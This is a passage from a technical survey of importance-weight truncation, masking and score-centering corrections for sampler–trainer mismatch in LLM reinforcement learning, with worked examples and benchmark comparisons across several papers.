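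On this account, the reported anchor is the safer default because its ratio includes both parts of the gap and the engine has already computed the probabilities. A recomputed or batch anchor can still work if the system keeps the remaining gap small. Nobody has yet tested this by swapping only the anchor in the Qwen team's setup, with and without replay.

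## Truncated importance sampling

An importance weight is needed to correct for whatever the clip leaves out, but a large weight amplifies noise. If the trainer gives a token six times the sampler's probability, the weight multiplies the token's advantage by six, along with any noise in it. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the weight. This makes training less noisy but leaves the correction incomplete, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether the cap helps.

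### Weighting whole responses or single tokens

The exact correction multiplies a response's gradient by the product of its token ratios, where each ratio is the token's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. In a series of posts that builds on *When Speed Kills Stability*, Li and Liu (2025) separate two kinds of error in such a correction. Bias is the gap between the average gradient estimate and the true gradient, and variance is how much the estimate changes from batch to batch.

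Li and Liu derive directly from the importance-sampling identity that the whole-response weight has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of tokens $T$. They give the order of the variance as $(1+\chi^2_{\max})^T$, where $\chi^2$ is the average squared ratio at one token, minus one.

In the earlier example of numerical mismatch, the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gave it 0.48. If a single other token takes up the difference, the average squared ratio is 1.0016. Over 100 such tokens, the product of the ratios has an average square of 1.17, but over 4,096 tokens the figure is about 700. The weights average one, so the effective sample size is about 1/700, and a batch of 1,024 responses is worth about one and a half. (Real responses are less extreme, because the engines agree much more closely on most tokens.)

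Weighting each token by its own ratio instead keeps the average squared weight at 1.0016, regardless of response length. But this gradient is biased because a token's own ratio doesn't correct for the earlier tokens, which also came from the sampler. Li and Liu put this bias at the order of $T^2\Delta_{\max}$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any token. The $T^2$ factor arises for the same reason as the $T(T-1)$ in the earlier error bound.

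In the two-token example, with the sampler at $p=0.4$ and the trained policy at $p=0.9$, the true slope of the reward is −1.6. Whole-response weights give this slope on average, while token weights give +0.4, which has the wrong sign. But whole-response weights vary more, so their effective sample size is 0.24 per sampled response, compared with 0.49 for token weights.

Li and Liu consider the bias of token-level weights tolerable when the gap comes from model updates, because the clip can limit those. When a large gap comes from the engines or from differences in expert choice, they recommend a capped whole-response weight. Even with such weights, a run in *Stable Asynchrony* collapsed after a brief spike in its gradients. It was training on long problems with several rounds of tool use, at a lag of two steps. VCPO, which adjusts the learning rate, stayed stable at the same lag and matched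 the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

### Capping the weight

Truncation is older than language-model training. Yu and colleagues trace it to a 2008 statistics paper by Edward Ionides, *Truncated Importance Sampling*, and to IMPALA, an asynchronous reinforcement learning system from 2018. Yao and colleagues applied it to the numerical mismatch between engines in August 2025, and within three weeks they could list five training libraries that had added it. Their weight is the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's at the same weights, up to a cap $C$:

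$$w_t=\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},\;C\right).$$

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the sampler gives it 0.05. In 1,000 samples at that prefix, the sampler draws the token about 50 times, while the trainer would have drawn it about 300 times. Weighting each of the 50 draws by the exact ratio, 6, raises the count to 300, but capping the weight at 2 raises it only to 100.

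In return, the cap makes the weights vary much less. If the trainer lowers the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor, each has a ratio of 0.74. The variance of the weight at this prefix is then 1.32 without the cap and 0.08 with it. The cap introduces bias by lowering the average weight from 1 to 0.8.

Capping the weights also reintroduces some drift. When every token has the same positive advantage, the expected update should be zero, as it is with exact weights. The expected update, measured as a slope in the token's probability, is −1.19 with no weights and −0.67 with capped weights. Truncation therefore removes a little under half of the drift toward the sampler.

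TIS sets no lower limit on the ratio, because a weight between zero and one cannot dominate a batch. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be one sixth, and TIS would leave it unchanged.

### Where the weight enters the loss

In PPO and GRPO, the capped weight multiplies the clipped term, as the uncapped weight does in decoupled PPO. The weight addresses numerical mismatch, and the clip addresses staleness within the batch. Li lists typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token weights and 2 to 10 for whole-response weights.

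No gradient flows through $w_t$, because both of its probabilities come from parameters that no longer change. Some systems instead use a plain policy gradient with one ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu_{\text{old}}$, to correct for both mismatch and staleness. This ratio changes as the optimizer updates $\theta$, but Li explains that the software must still treat it as a constant. The ratio only converts an average over the sampler's tokens into one over the trainer's. It multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, which already accounts for the effect of changing $\theta$.

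Getting this wrong is not a small error. If the software differentiates the product $w\log\pi_\theta$ in full, a token under the cap contributes

$$w\,(1+\log\pi_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

instead of $w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. At a probability of 0.30, the extra factor is −0.20, so training would make a good token less likely. The sign is wrong for every token with a probability below about 0.37.

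### Results on dense models and quantized samplers

Yao and colleagues' patches to vLLM, including a 32-bit output layer, narrowed the gap between the engines but did not close it. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs with and without TIS, and the run with TIS did better.

How much TIS helps depends on the setting. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a lecture on this work, reports that the mismatch destabilized Qwen2.5-32B on hard mathematics problems but may have been negligible when the same model trained on GSM8K. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small gap between the engines, TIS did not always help, but it did no harm.

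The lecture also compares TIS with other corrections in PPO training of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The largest difference between the engines' probabilities for a token was about 0.4 with ordinary rollouts and about 1.0 when the sampler used 8-bit integers (INT8). Only TIS worked consistently. Uncapped weights amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable. Putting the sampler's probability into the clipped ratio also failed. Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the clip blocking tokens even before the first update.

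A correction that tolerates a larger gap lets engineers use a faster, less precise sampler. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) released FlashRL, a patch that lets vLLM generate rollouts in INT8 or FP8 during training. In their 32-billion-parameter setup, generation took about 70% of the training time. Without TIS, training on 8-bit rollouts led to much lower accuracy than training on BF16 rollouts. With TIS, training on INT8 rollouts matched the accuracy of BF16 rollouts with TIS and exceeded that of BF16 rollouts without it.

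*FP8-RL* (Qiu et al., 2026) reports a similar result with FP8 rollouts on dense and mixture-of-experts models. Generation was up to 44% faster, and the models learned about as well as with BF16. The method combined token-level truncation or masking with other measures, such as recalibrating the 8-bit format, so the result does not isolate the effect of the cap.

### The Qwen team's ablation

The clearest evidence that training needs some correction comes from Zheng and colleagues. Without the importance weight, their runs with one update per batch soon collapsed, even with routing replay, and the variety of the model's token choices dropped sharply.

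Zheng and colleagues conclude that the weight is an inherent part of the surrogate, and that an objective without it no longer approximates the true one. They also tested dividing each response's loss by the response's length, as GRPO does. This also breaks the match between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient, but the run scored lower without becoming unstable. Whether a departure from the surrogate causes collapse therefore depends on the kind of departure.

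All the weighted runs capped the weight at 5, and the team reported no uncapped run. The ablation therefore shows that a capped weight is much better than no weight, but not whether the cap itself helped.

### When the cap hurts

Qi and colleagues tested a plain importance-weighted policy gradient and the Qwen team's MiniRL, each with and without a cap, on their 1,460 solvable problems. Both capped versions collapsed earlier and performed much worse than the uncapped ones, the opposite of what Yao's group found.

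Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap mainly affects rare tokens. A low-probability token can easily have a large ratio, so TIS truncates it more often and shrinks its share of the gradient. PPO's clip has the same bias. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

Part of the conflict comes from the different baselines. The 32-billion-parameter runs and the Qwen ablation compared a capped weight with no weight, whereas Qi's group compared a capped weight with an uncapped one. A capped weight can be better than no weight but worse than an uncapped one.

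The ratios also differed. Yao's cap applies to the ratio between the two engines' token probabilities at the same model weights. In Qi's runs, the ratio compared the trained policy with the sampling policy, and each round had four gradient steps, so the ratio also included staleness. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.30. The ratio of 6 then reflects a real change in the policy, and a cap of 3 halves the token's weight. If the token is bad, the cap also halves the gradient that would lower its probability. This might explain why the capped runs failed sooner, although nobody has checked.

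The uncapped versions in Qi's experiment collapsed too. One had no trust region, and the other clipped relative to the recomputed anchor. The experiment shows that a cap can make an unstable run collapse sooner, but it doesn't show that a cap would destabilize a run with a working trust region.

The 0.5-billion-parameter comparison is harder to reconcile, because there it was the uncapped weight that failed. By the usual bias-variance reasoning, a cap should help when a few ratios are enormous and the batch is small, since a larger batch reduces variance but not bias. Qi's group used small updates of 128 responses, which should have favoured the cap. The size of the largest ratios may have decided the outcome, but neither comparison reports enough about them to tell.

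### Separating disagreement from confidence

Yu and colleagues propose a cap that doesn't single out rare tokens. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's, both at the same weights. Their measure of disagreement is the difference in log-odds,

$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{\varepsilon}=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying $e^\varepsilon$ by $1-p$ gives $p(1-q)/q$, which is $p/q-p$. The ratio $k=p/q$ is therefore

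$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{or}\qquad k-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The second form splits the ratio's distance from 1 into two factors: how much the engines' outputs differ, and how uncertain the trainer's prediction is.

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the sampler gives it 0.05. The importance ratio is 6, and $e^\varepsilon$, the ratio of the odds, is 8.14. If the trainer gives another token 0.99 and the log-odds differ by the same $\varepsilon$, the sampler gives it 0.924 and the importance ratio is only 1.07. A fixed cap of 2 cuts the first token's weight by two thirds and doesn't change the second's.

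This would be reasonable if engines disagreed more about uncertain tokens, but their disagreement hardly depends on uncertainty. On a mixture-of-experts model, the median of $\varepsilon$ stayed at zero and its spread changed by less than a factor of two as the uncertainty $1-p$ ranged over six orders of magnitude.

The identity also shows why exact weights are risky for such models. After reinforcement learning, the average of $e^\varepsilon$ was 7.07, but the average of its square was 9.2 million, nearly all of which must come from a few tokens with extreme disagreements. The second figure overstates the danger because the factor $1-p$ shrinks the disagreement before it enters the weight. With this factor, the average square is 22.9, which still reduces the effective sample size of exact token weights to about 4% of the batch.

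Nearly all the variance comes from one side. Tokens with a ratio above one accounted for 99.96% of it.

### Calibrated importance sampling

Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), the method of Yu and colleagues, caps $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$ instead of capping the ratio. By the identity, the weight becomes

$$w=\min\big(k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big).$$

The cap on the ratio gets tighter as the trainer gets more confident. With their default of $\lambda=2.3$, CIS and a fixed cap of 2 compare as follows:

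| Trainer's probability | CIS cap on the ratio | $e^\varepsilon$ at which CIS acts | $e^\varepsilon$ at which a fixed cap of 2 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.19 | 3.3 | 2.05 |
| 0.30 | 2.61 | 3.3 | 2.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.23 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 3.3 | 101 |

Under CIS, the token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 has a weight of 2.61 instead of 2. CIS is looser than the cap of 2 when the trainer probability is below 0.565 and tighter when it is above. It therefore truncates far more high-confidence tokens, but reduces each one's weight only slightly.

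For extremely confident tokens, the cap would be so close to one that rounding in the stored log-probabilities could trigger it. Yu and colleagues therefore kept $1-p$ at or above 0.005 in the formula.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems, with three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
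|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS on tokens | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| TIS on whole responses | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

These runs compare no correction, exact weights and capped weights (TIS) under one recipe. TIS beat no correction on all three models, by less than one point. It beat exact weights on two models and lost on the third, where its results varied a lot between seeds. These results don't give much support to either side of the dispute over the cap. Training in FP16, which worked very well in the earlier tests, gained at most 0.3 points over no correction.

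CIS had the highest average on every model, but it led the closest competitor by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the lead also depends on a well-chosen $\lambda$. The other positive values that Yu and colleagues tried gave scores between 32.5 and 34.1, all below IcePop, which gives zero weight to tokens with out-of-range ratios. No uncorrected run ended with a lower average than the untrained model, so the comparison tests how well the methods help models learn more than whether they prevent collapse.

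The variations on Qwen1.5-MoE are more informative about truncation than the main comparison. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens, and CIS truncated 3.8%. With the fixed cap, average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model, although results varied widely between seeds. Since the amount of truncation was similar, the difference must have come from which tokens were truncated, and the fixed cap truncated tokens about which the model was unsure. This is the best evidence so far for Qi's hypothesis that truncating rare tokens is what lowers accuracy.

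Raising the small weights was even worse. Average accuracy fell to 6.0% when Yu and colleagues added a lower limit of $(1+p)/2$. One likely reason is that the limit keeps tokens in the update that the trainer would almost never generate. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer gives it 0.001, the exact weight is about 0.001, which nearly removes the token from the update. The lower limit raises that weight to about 0.5.

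CIS still corrects only the choice of the next token, so the bias from the sampler's prefixes remains. It relies on PPO's clip to limit staleness.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift without using a ratio at all. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average score at each prefix, which changes the update for a sampled token $y_t$ to

$$\hat A_t\left(u(y_t)-\sum_v\mu_{\text{old}}(v)\,u(v)\right).$$

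In the earlier example of drift, the scores of A and B were +2 and −2, with an average of 0.08 under the sampler. Centering subtracts this average, so the scores become 1.92 and −2.08 and now average to zero. If both tokens have the same advantage, the expected update is then zero.

To save memory, Marek and Ryabinin store the sampler's probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens, $H$, and assume that the sampler's remaining probabilities are the trainer's multiplied by a constant $c$. Because the trainer's own average score is zero, the unlikely tokens then drop out:

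$$\sum_v\mu_{\text{old}}(v)\,u(v)\approx\sum_{v\in H}\big(\mu_{\text{old}}(v)-c\,\pi_\theta(v)\big)\,u(v).$$

The constant is the sampler's total probability outside $H$ divided by the trainer's. In the reported tests, storing 128 or even 32 tokens worked as well as using the full distribution.

Score centering uses no ratio, so no single token can get an enormous weight, and there is no cap to choose. But it doesn't correct for how often each token is sampled. In the earlier example, a token has probability 0.30 under the model and 0.05 under the sampler. If that token has an advantage of 1 and all others have zero, the true gradient with respect to its probability is 1, which exact weighting recovers on average. Score centering gives 0.23 because the sampler draws the token too rarely, so the model learns from it in the right direction but at less than a quarter of the proper rate.

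The loss is negligible for ordinary rounding differences. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, the same calculation gives 0.998 instead of 1. This fits the results of Li, Zhou and Lan, who found that centering alone matched training on fresh samples when the sampler was 8-bit but did much worse than importance weighting when the sampler was stale.

The trainer can also combine the two corrections by weighting each score first and then subtracting the sampler's average of the weighted scores. That average is zero, apart from sampling noise, when the token weights are exact, but not when they are capped. For the token above, TIS with a cap of 2 and centering gives a gradient of 0.37. Centering removes the drift that the cap reintroduced, but the signal is still well short of 1 because centering cannot restore the weight that truncation removed.

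*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a per-token penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the sampling policy. Unlike GRPO's penalty, it discourages movement away from the sampling policy, and so discourages the large changes in token frequency that centering does not correct.

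## Masking tokens and whole responses

Truncation caps the weight of a token with an extreme ratio, whereas masked importance sampling (MIS) sets that weight to zero. Some methods drop only the token, and others drop the whole response.

### Why discard instead of cap

The blog post *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* (2026) makes the case for discarding samples with extreme ratios instead of capping the ratios. Extreme ratios tend to occur where the sampler's probability is close to the limit of numerical precision, so the ratio itself may be wrong. Capping treats the extreme ratio as noise in a usable sample and keeps the token in the update, so the error can become a lasting bias. The post recommends capping when the engines mostly agree and masking when serious disagreements are common.

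But importance sampling is exact whatever makes the two policies differ, as long as both recorded probabilities are right, so a numerical cause alone doesn't justify discarding a token. If the engine draws a token with probability 0.000002 but records 0.000001, the ratio is twice what it should be, and a mask limits the resulting error. But the same mask also discards large ratios that are correct.

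In the earlier example, the trainer gives a token six times the sampler's probability. A cap of 2 counts each draw of that token twice, while a mask with an upper limit of 5 doesn't count it at all. When every token at that prefix has the same positive advantage, the drift is −1.19 without weights, −1.00 with the mask, and −0.67 with the cap. The mask removes less of the drift than the cap does because draws of other tokens still lower this token's probability, while its own draws no longer raise it.

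### IcePop and KPop

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced IcePop for mixture-of-experts models after finding larger gaps between the engines in these models than in a dense model. The gaps appeared at some positions even before training and tended to be wider late in a response. They argued that correcting for them with importance weights may stop improving benchmark scores as training continues.

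IcePop uses the ratio $k_t=\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ between the two engines at the same weights:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}k_t,&\alpha\le k_t\le\beta,\\0,&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weight multiplies PPO's clipped term, as it does in TIS. The Ling Team used it with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=5$ to train Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on responses of up to 65,536 tokens (*Every Step Evolves*, 2025). In a smaller test on the 16.8-billion-parameter Ring-mini-2.0, IcePop scored higher than TIS on AIME25 while masking only one or two tokens per thousand. A narrower interval made training unstable.

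*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on another large model, uses the same limits and explains that it masks instead of clipping because excessive ratios cause noisy updates. The model's benchmark scores were still rising when training stopped, but a single run can't show that masking was responsible without a comparison run that capped the ratios instead.

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop IcePop, report that it masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the engines kept widening. The trainer's probabilities for newly generated tokens also fell, and training became less stable. Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that masking and clipping only suppress extreme samples and can even cause long runs to collapse.

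Part of the problem is that a fixed interval treats rare and common tokens alike. A ratio can exceed 5 only if the sampler's probability is below 0.2, so the upper limit never affects a token that the sampler considered likely. KPop, the replacement that Guo's group proposes, instead measures a KL divergence over the same two outcomes as DPPO's mask, the sampled token and everything else. With $p$ for the trainer's probability and $q$ for the sampler's, the divergence from trainer to sampler is

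$$D_{\text{bin}}=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KPop drops a token when the divergence is too large.

IcePop drops the earlier token, whose probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, although the KL divergence is only 0.036. It keeps a token that has probability 0.9 under the sampler and 0.5 under the trainer, because the ratio is 0.56, although the divergence is 0.51. A KL threshold between those two values would keep the first token and drop the second.

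In the comparison by Yu and colleagues described earlier, KPop's different choice of tokens didn't lead to consistently better results. The table adds KPop and whole-response masking to the earlier average accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
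| Whole-response masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |

IcePop and KPop are too close to rank, given the variation between seeds. Training also didn't collapse in these runs when no correction was applied, so they can't show whether KPop fixes the instability that Guo's group observed.

### Masking by the product of ratios

Liu and colleagues applied masking to whole responses after their tool-using runs failed. The weight is the product of the token ratios, and the response is dropped if that product is out of range:

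$$w(y)=\begin{cases}\rho(y),&C_{\min}\le\rho(y)\le C_{\max},\\0,&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\rho(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

With $C_{\min}=0$, only the upper limit applies. Whole-response masking was the best BF16 correction in the FP16 experiments described earlier, but it did less well in Yu's comparison.

A fixed limit on the product of token ratios is stricter for longer responses. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.001, the product is 1.11 for a 100-token response and $e^4\approx55$ for a 4,000-token response. An upper limit of 2 would drop every such response longer than 693 tokens, even though the per-token mismatch between the engines is the same at every length.

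Real token log-ratios have mixed signs and partly cancel, but their sum still varies more in longer responses. Suppose the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the response weights average one. Masking responses with weights above 2 then drops almost no 100-token responses but about 12% of 4,000-token ones. These dropped responses carry about 53% of the total importance weight, so the mask removes more than half of the correction.

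### Masking by the geometric mean

Taking the $T$-th root of the product, as GSPO does, removes this dependence on length:

$$\rho_{\text{geo}}(y)=\rho(y)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right).$$

The trainer keeps the response if $\rho_{\text{geo}}$ lies between two limits. For the response with 4,000 log-ratios of 0.001, the geometric mean is 1.001. The verl library added this mask in October 2025, and Liu and colleagues report that it resolved another user's training crash with the Megatron engine.

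As in GSPO, however, averaging hides isolated faults. Suppose the engines agree on all but one of 4,000 tokens, to which the sampler gives 0.9 and the trainer gives 0.001. The log-ratio of that token is −6.8, but the geometric mean of the response is still 0.998. The table compares this response with the earlier one:

| Measure | Every log-ratio is 0.001 | One token falls from 0.9 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
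| Product of ratios | 55 | 0.0011 |
| Geometric mean | 1.001 | 0.998 |
| Largest $\tfrac12(\log\rho_t)^2$ at any token | 0.0000005 | 23 |

A product mask rejects the second response only if the mask has a lower limit. A limit on the worst token easily rejects the second response and accepts the first. Opposite errors also cancel in the geometric mean, so a response with one ratio of 900 and another of 1/900 has the same geometric mean as one on which the engines agree exactly.

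### DeepSeek-V3.2's mask for negative responses

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, uses a related average but applies it only to responses with negative advantage. Its rule drops a response when

$$\hat A<0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}>\delta.$$

*A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* shows that this is a geometric-mean mask with only a lower limit, $e^{-\delta}$. The ratio is the trained policy's probability divided by the probability the inference engine reported, so it includes both staleness and numerical mismatch. Training also keeps PPO's clip.

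DeepSeek argues that a model learns a lot from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. If the trained policy already gives a bad response a much lower probability, lowering it further brings little benefit and may do harm. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that blocking a small number of updates with negative advantage was enough to stabilize training, although their mask acted on tokens rather than whole responses. Like the geometric mean, DeepSeek's average changes little when one token's probability changes a lot. The token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001 adds only 0.0017 to the average of a 4,000-token response.

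In Swift, this mask is off by default and has no preset threshold. If the inference engine's probabilities are missing, the library uses recomputed ones. The mask then measures only staleness, and a response can pass however much the engines' probabilities differ.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues drop a response if its worst token exceeds a KL limit. One training step of their method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), works as follows:

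1. The sampler generates $N$ responses and stores its full next-token distribution at every position.
2. The trainer computes its own distributions for the same positions.
3. For each response, the trainer calculates the KL divergence from sampler to trainer at every position and keeps the response only if the largest value is at most $\delta$.
4. The trainer weights each token in the remaining responses by its importance ratio and updates the model.

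It divides the gradient by $N$, not by the number of responses kept, so rejections also shrink the step.

The exact divergence needs no extra model calculations, but storing the full distributions for one 4,096-token response takes about 1.2 GB with a 150,000-token vocabulary and 16-bit numbers. Li and colleagues suggest two substitutes that need only the sampled token's ratio. For the maximum they use $\tfrac12(\log\rho_t)^2$, which has the same value whether the ratio rises or falls by a given factor. For an average they use $\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t$, whose mean under the sampler is exactly the KL divergence. Neither supports their formal guarantee, because the sampled token's probability can stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes.

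### Does dropping whole responses restore the guarantee?

The guarantee behind TRM depends on the largest token divergence between the two policies. Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens cannot restore this guarantee, because removing a token's gradient changes the loss but leaves the policies as far apart as before.

The objection is correct, but it applies equally to dropping whole responses. Li and colleagues accept this in their detailed analysis. If the KL limit holds at every prefix the sampler can reach, no response breaks it and the mask removes nothing. If the limit fails somewhere, the mask may remove responses, but the error bound no longer applies. The masked surrogate is then a different objective, and a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that it is close to the original, because the few rejected responses may have very large ratios. Li and colleagues nevertheless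 present TRM in their abstract as making the guarantee possible.

They give masking two more modest roles. It removes destructive responses from the batch, and its acceptance rate tests whether the KL limit holds. For this test they recommend an acceptance rate above 70%, but that threshold has no special meaning in the theory, because a single rejection proves that the limit fails somewhere. Full acceptance doesn't prove that the limit holds everywhere. If all 512 responses in a batch pass, the true rejection rate is probably below 0.6%, but a rarer prefix could still exceed the limit by any amount.

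Li and colleagues also derive a guarantee that doesn't assume the limit holds everywhere. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge G_{\text{mask}}(\pi)-B-r-D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{seq}}.$$

$G_{\text{mask}}$ is the surrogate gain on accepted responses, $B$ is a bound on its error, $r$ is the rejection rate, and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{seq}}$ is the total variation distance between the policies' distributions over whole responses. An update is certain to help if the right-hand side is positive.

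The reward earned on accepted responses can change by at most $D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{seq}}$, and the surrogate can overstate that change by at most $B$. $G_{\text{mask}}$ therefore never exceeds $B+D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{seq}}$, and the right-hand side of the inequality is at most $-r$. The inequality bounds how much an update can hurt, but it cannot show that the update improves the policy.

Dropping responses can also remove the evidence most needed to correct the policy. In the two-token example, suppose training has raised the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.9. The policy now writes "AA" 81% of the time and gets no reward for it. The product of ratios for "AA" is 5.06, so an upper limit of 2 drops every such response. With the average reward of 0.48 as baseline, the expected slope is −0.74, compared with −1.08 if the weight is capped at 2 and −1.6 with exact weights. The large ratio here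 comes from a real change in the policy, and the dropped responses are the evidence that this change was a mistake.

Dropping the whole response is easier to justify when a numerical fault causes the mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities. If the sampler chose a token to which the trainer gives almost no probability, the rest of the response continues from an unlikely prefix. Masking the token removes its own gradient, but the trainer still learns from everything after it. The final reward also depends on that token and affects the advantage of every earlier token.

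### The Trust Region Masking experiments

For the Qwen3-8B-Base runs mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues ran GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with vLLM for inference and FSDP for training. They sampled 16 responses per problem and averaged AIME25 scores over 32 attempts. They tracked the gap between the policies by averaging the log-ratio over each response, then averaging the absolute values of those results over the batch.

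PPO's clip produced a larger gap and a lower score than token-level importance weighting without a clip. TRM kept the gap small and the score rising. A limit of 0.001 on the average KL worked, as did the earlier limit of 0.05 on the worst token's KL. Doubling either limit alone, to 0.002 or 0.1, made training fail, but applying both doubled limits together worked. This suggests that the limit on the worst token removes isolated faults, while the limit on the average removes widespread drift.

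These runs show that TRM can stabilize training where clipping fails. They don't test the claim that token masking is inadequate, because none of them masks single tokens. In Yu's comparison, IcePop, which masks tokens, scored higher than whole-response masking on all three models. That comparison doesn't test TRM, though, because the whole-response method used the product of ratios and the models were trained on GSM8K, whose problems usually need much shorter answers than competition mathematics.

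### Truncation and rejection together

A token cap could handle isolated disagreement, while a response mask handles widespread disagreement. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested combinations of the two on Qwen3-1.7B, using the 1,460 solvable problems. It compared them with VeXact, the inference engine that matches the trainer exactly, so a good correction should reproduce the reward curve that VeXact achieves without correction.

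The paper compares four methods that each compute a score for a response from its token ratios and drop the response if the score exceeds 0.001. The score is the sum over tokens of either $K_1=-\log\rho$ or $K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio being checked.

| Ratio used for rejection | Score | Token cap | Policy in the clip's denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy to sampler | $K_3$ | none | sampler | lowest reward of the two without a cap |
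| Trainer to sampler at the same weights | $K_3$ | none | sampler | higher reward |
| Trainer to sampler at the same weights | $K_3$ | 2 | recomputed | close to VeXact |
| Trainer to sampler at the same weights | $K_1$ | 2 | recomputed | close to VeXact |

Rejection worked better when it was based only on the numerical mismatch. According to the paper, PPO's clip already limits how far the policy moves during training, so the mask is more useful for checking where that movement starts. DeepSeek-V3.2's mask, by contrast, includes staleness as well as the mismatch, but it applies only to responses with negative advantage.

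The combination of truncation and rejection tracked VeXact most closely. This doesn't show how much truncation contributed, because adding it also changed the policy in the clip's denominator, and no run used truncation alone.

The paper's formulas sum the score over the response, but Li and colleagues apply the limit of 0.001 to an average. Applied to a sum of $K_3$, this limit would reject any response containing a single ratio of 1.05, which contributes 0.0012, so the runs presumably used averages. If so, the $K_1$ version is a geometric-mean mask with only a lower limit, and it did about as well as the $K_3$ version, in which opposite errors cannot cancel.

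### Lost data and the bias against long responses

A longer response is more likely to break a limit on its worst token, even when the limit is the same for every length. If each token independently breaks the limit with probability $v$, a response of $T$ tokens survives with probability $(1-v)^T$. At one violation per 10,000 tokens, 95% of 500-token responses survive, 67% of 4,000-token ones and only 4% of 32,000-token ones. Li and colleagues point out that this penalizes long chains of reasoning, which hard problems often need.

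Token masking discards far less data than rejecting whole responses. IcePop masked one or two tokens per thousand on Ring-mini-2.0. If a trainer instead dropped a whole 4,000-token response whenever one token left the interval, a rate of one per thousand would leave about 2% of the responses. These tokens probably cluster in some responses, so the real share would be higher. Rejecting a response also wastes the time spent generating it, and generation takes up a large part of training time.

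To reduce the length bias, Li and colleagues suggest dropping a response when the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over its tokens exceeds a limit between 0.03 and 0.10. But a token whose probability decreases can add at most 1 to the sum being averaged. In a 4,000-token response, one ratio of 900 adds 0.22 to the average, while the token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001 adds only 0.00025. Another variant gives more weight to early tokens, since more of the response depends on them, but the experiments test neither variant.

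Masking whole responses also unbalances GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within each group. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two right answers have advantages of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones have −0.58 each. If a mask drops two of the wrong answers after the trainer has computed the advantages, the rest sum to +1.15. A mask like DeepSeek's, which drops only responses with negative advantages, always shifts the total upward, so it can bring back some of the drift toward the sampler that group-centred rewards reduce.

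### Sensitivity to thresholds

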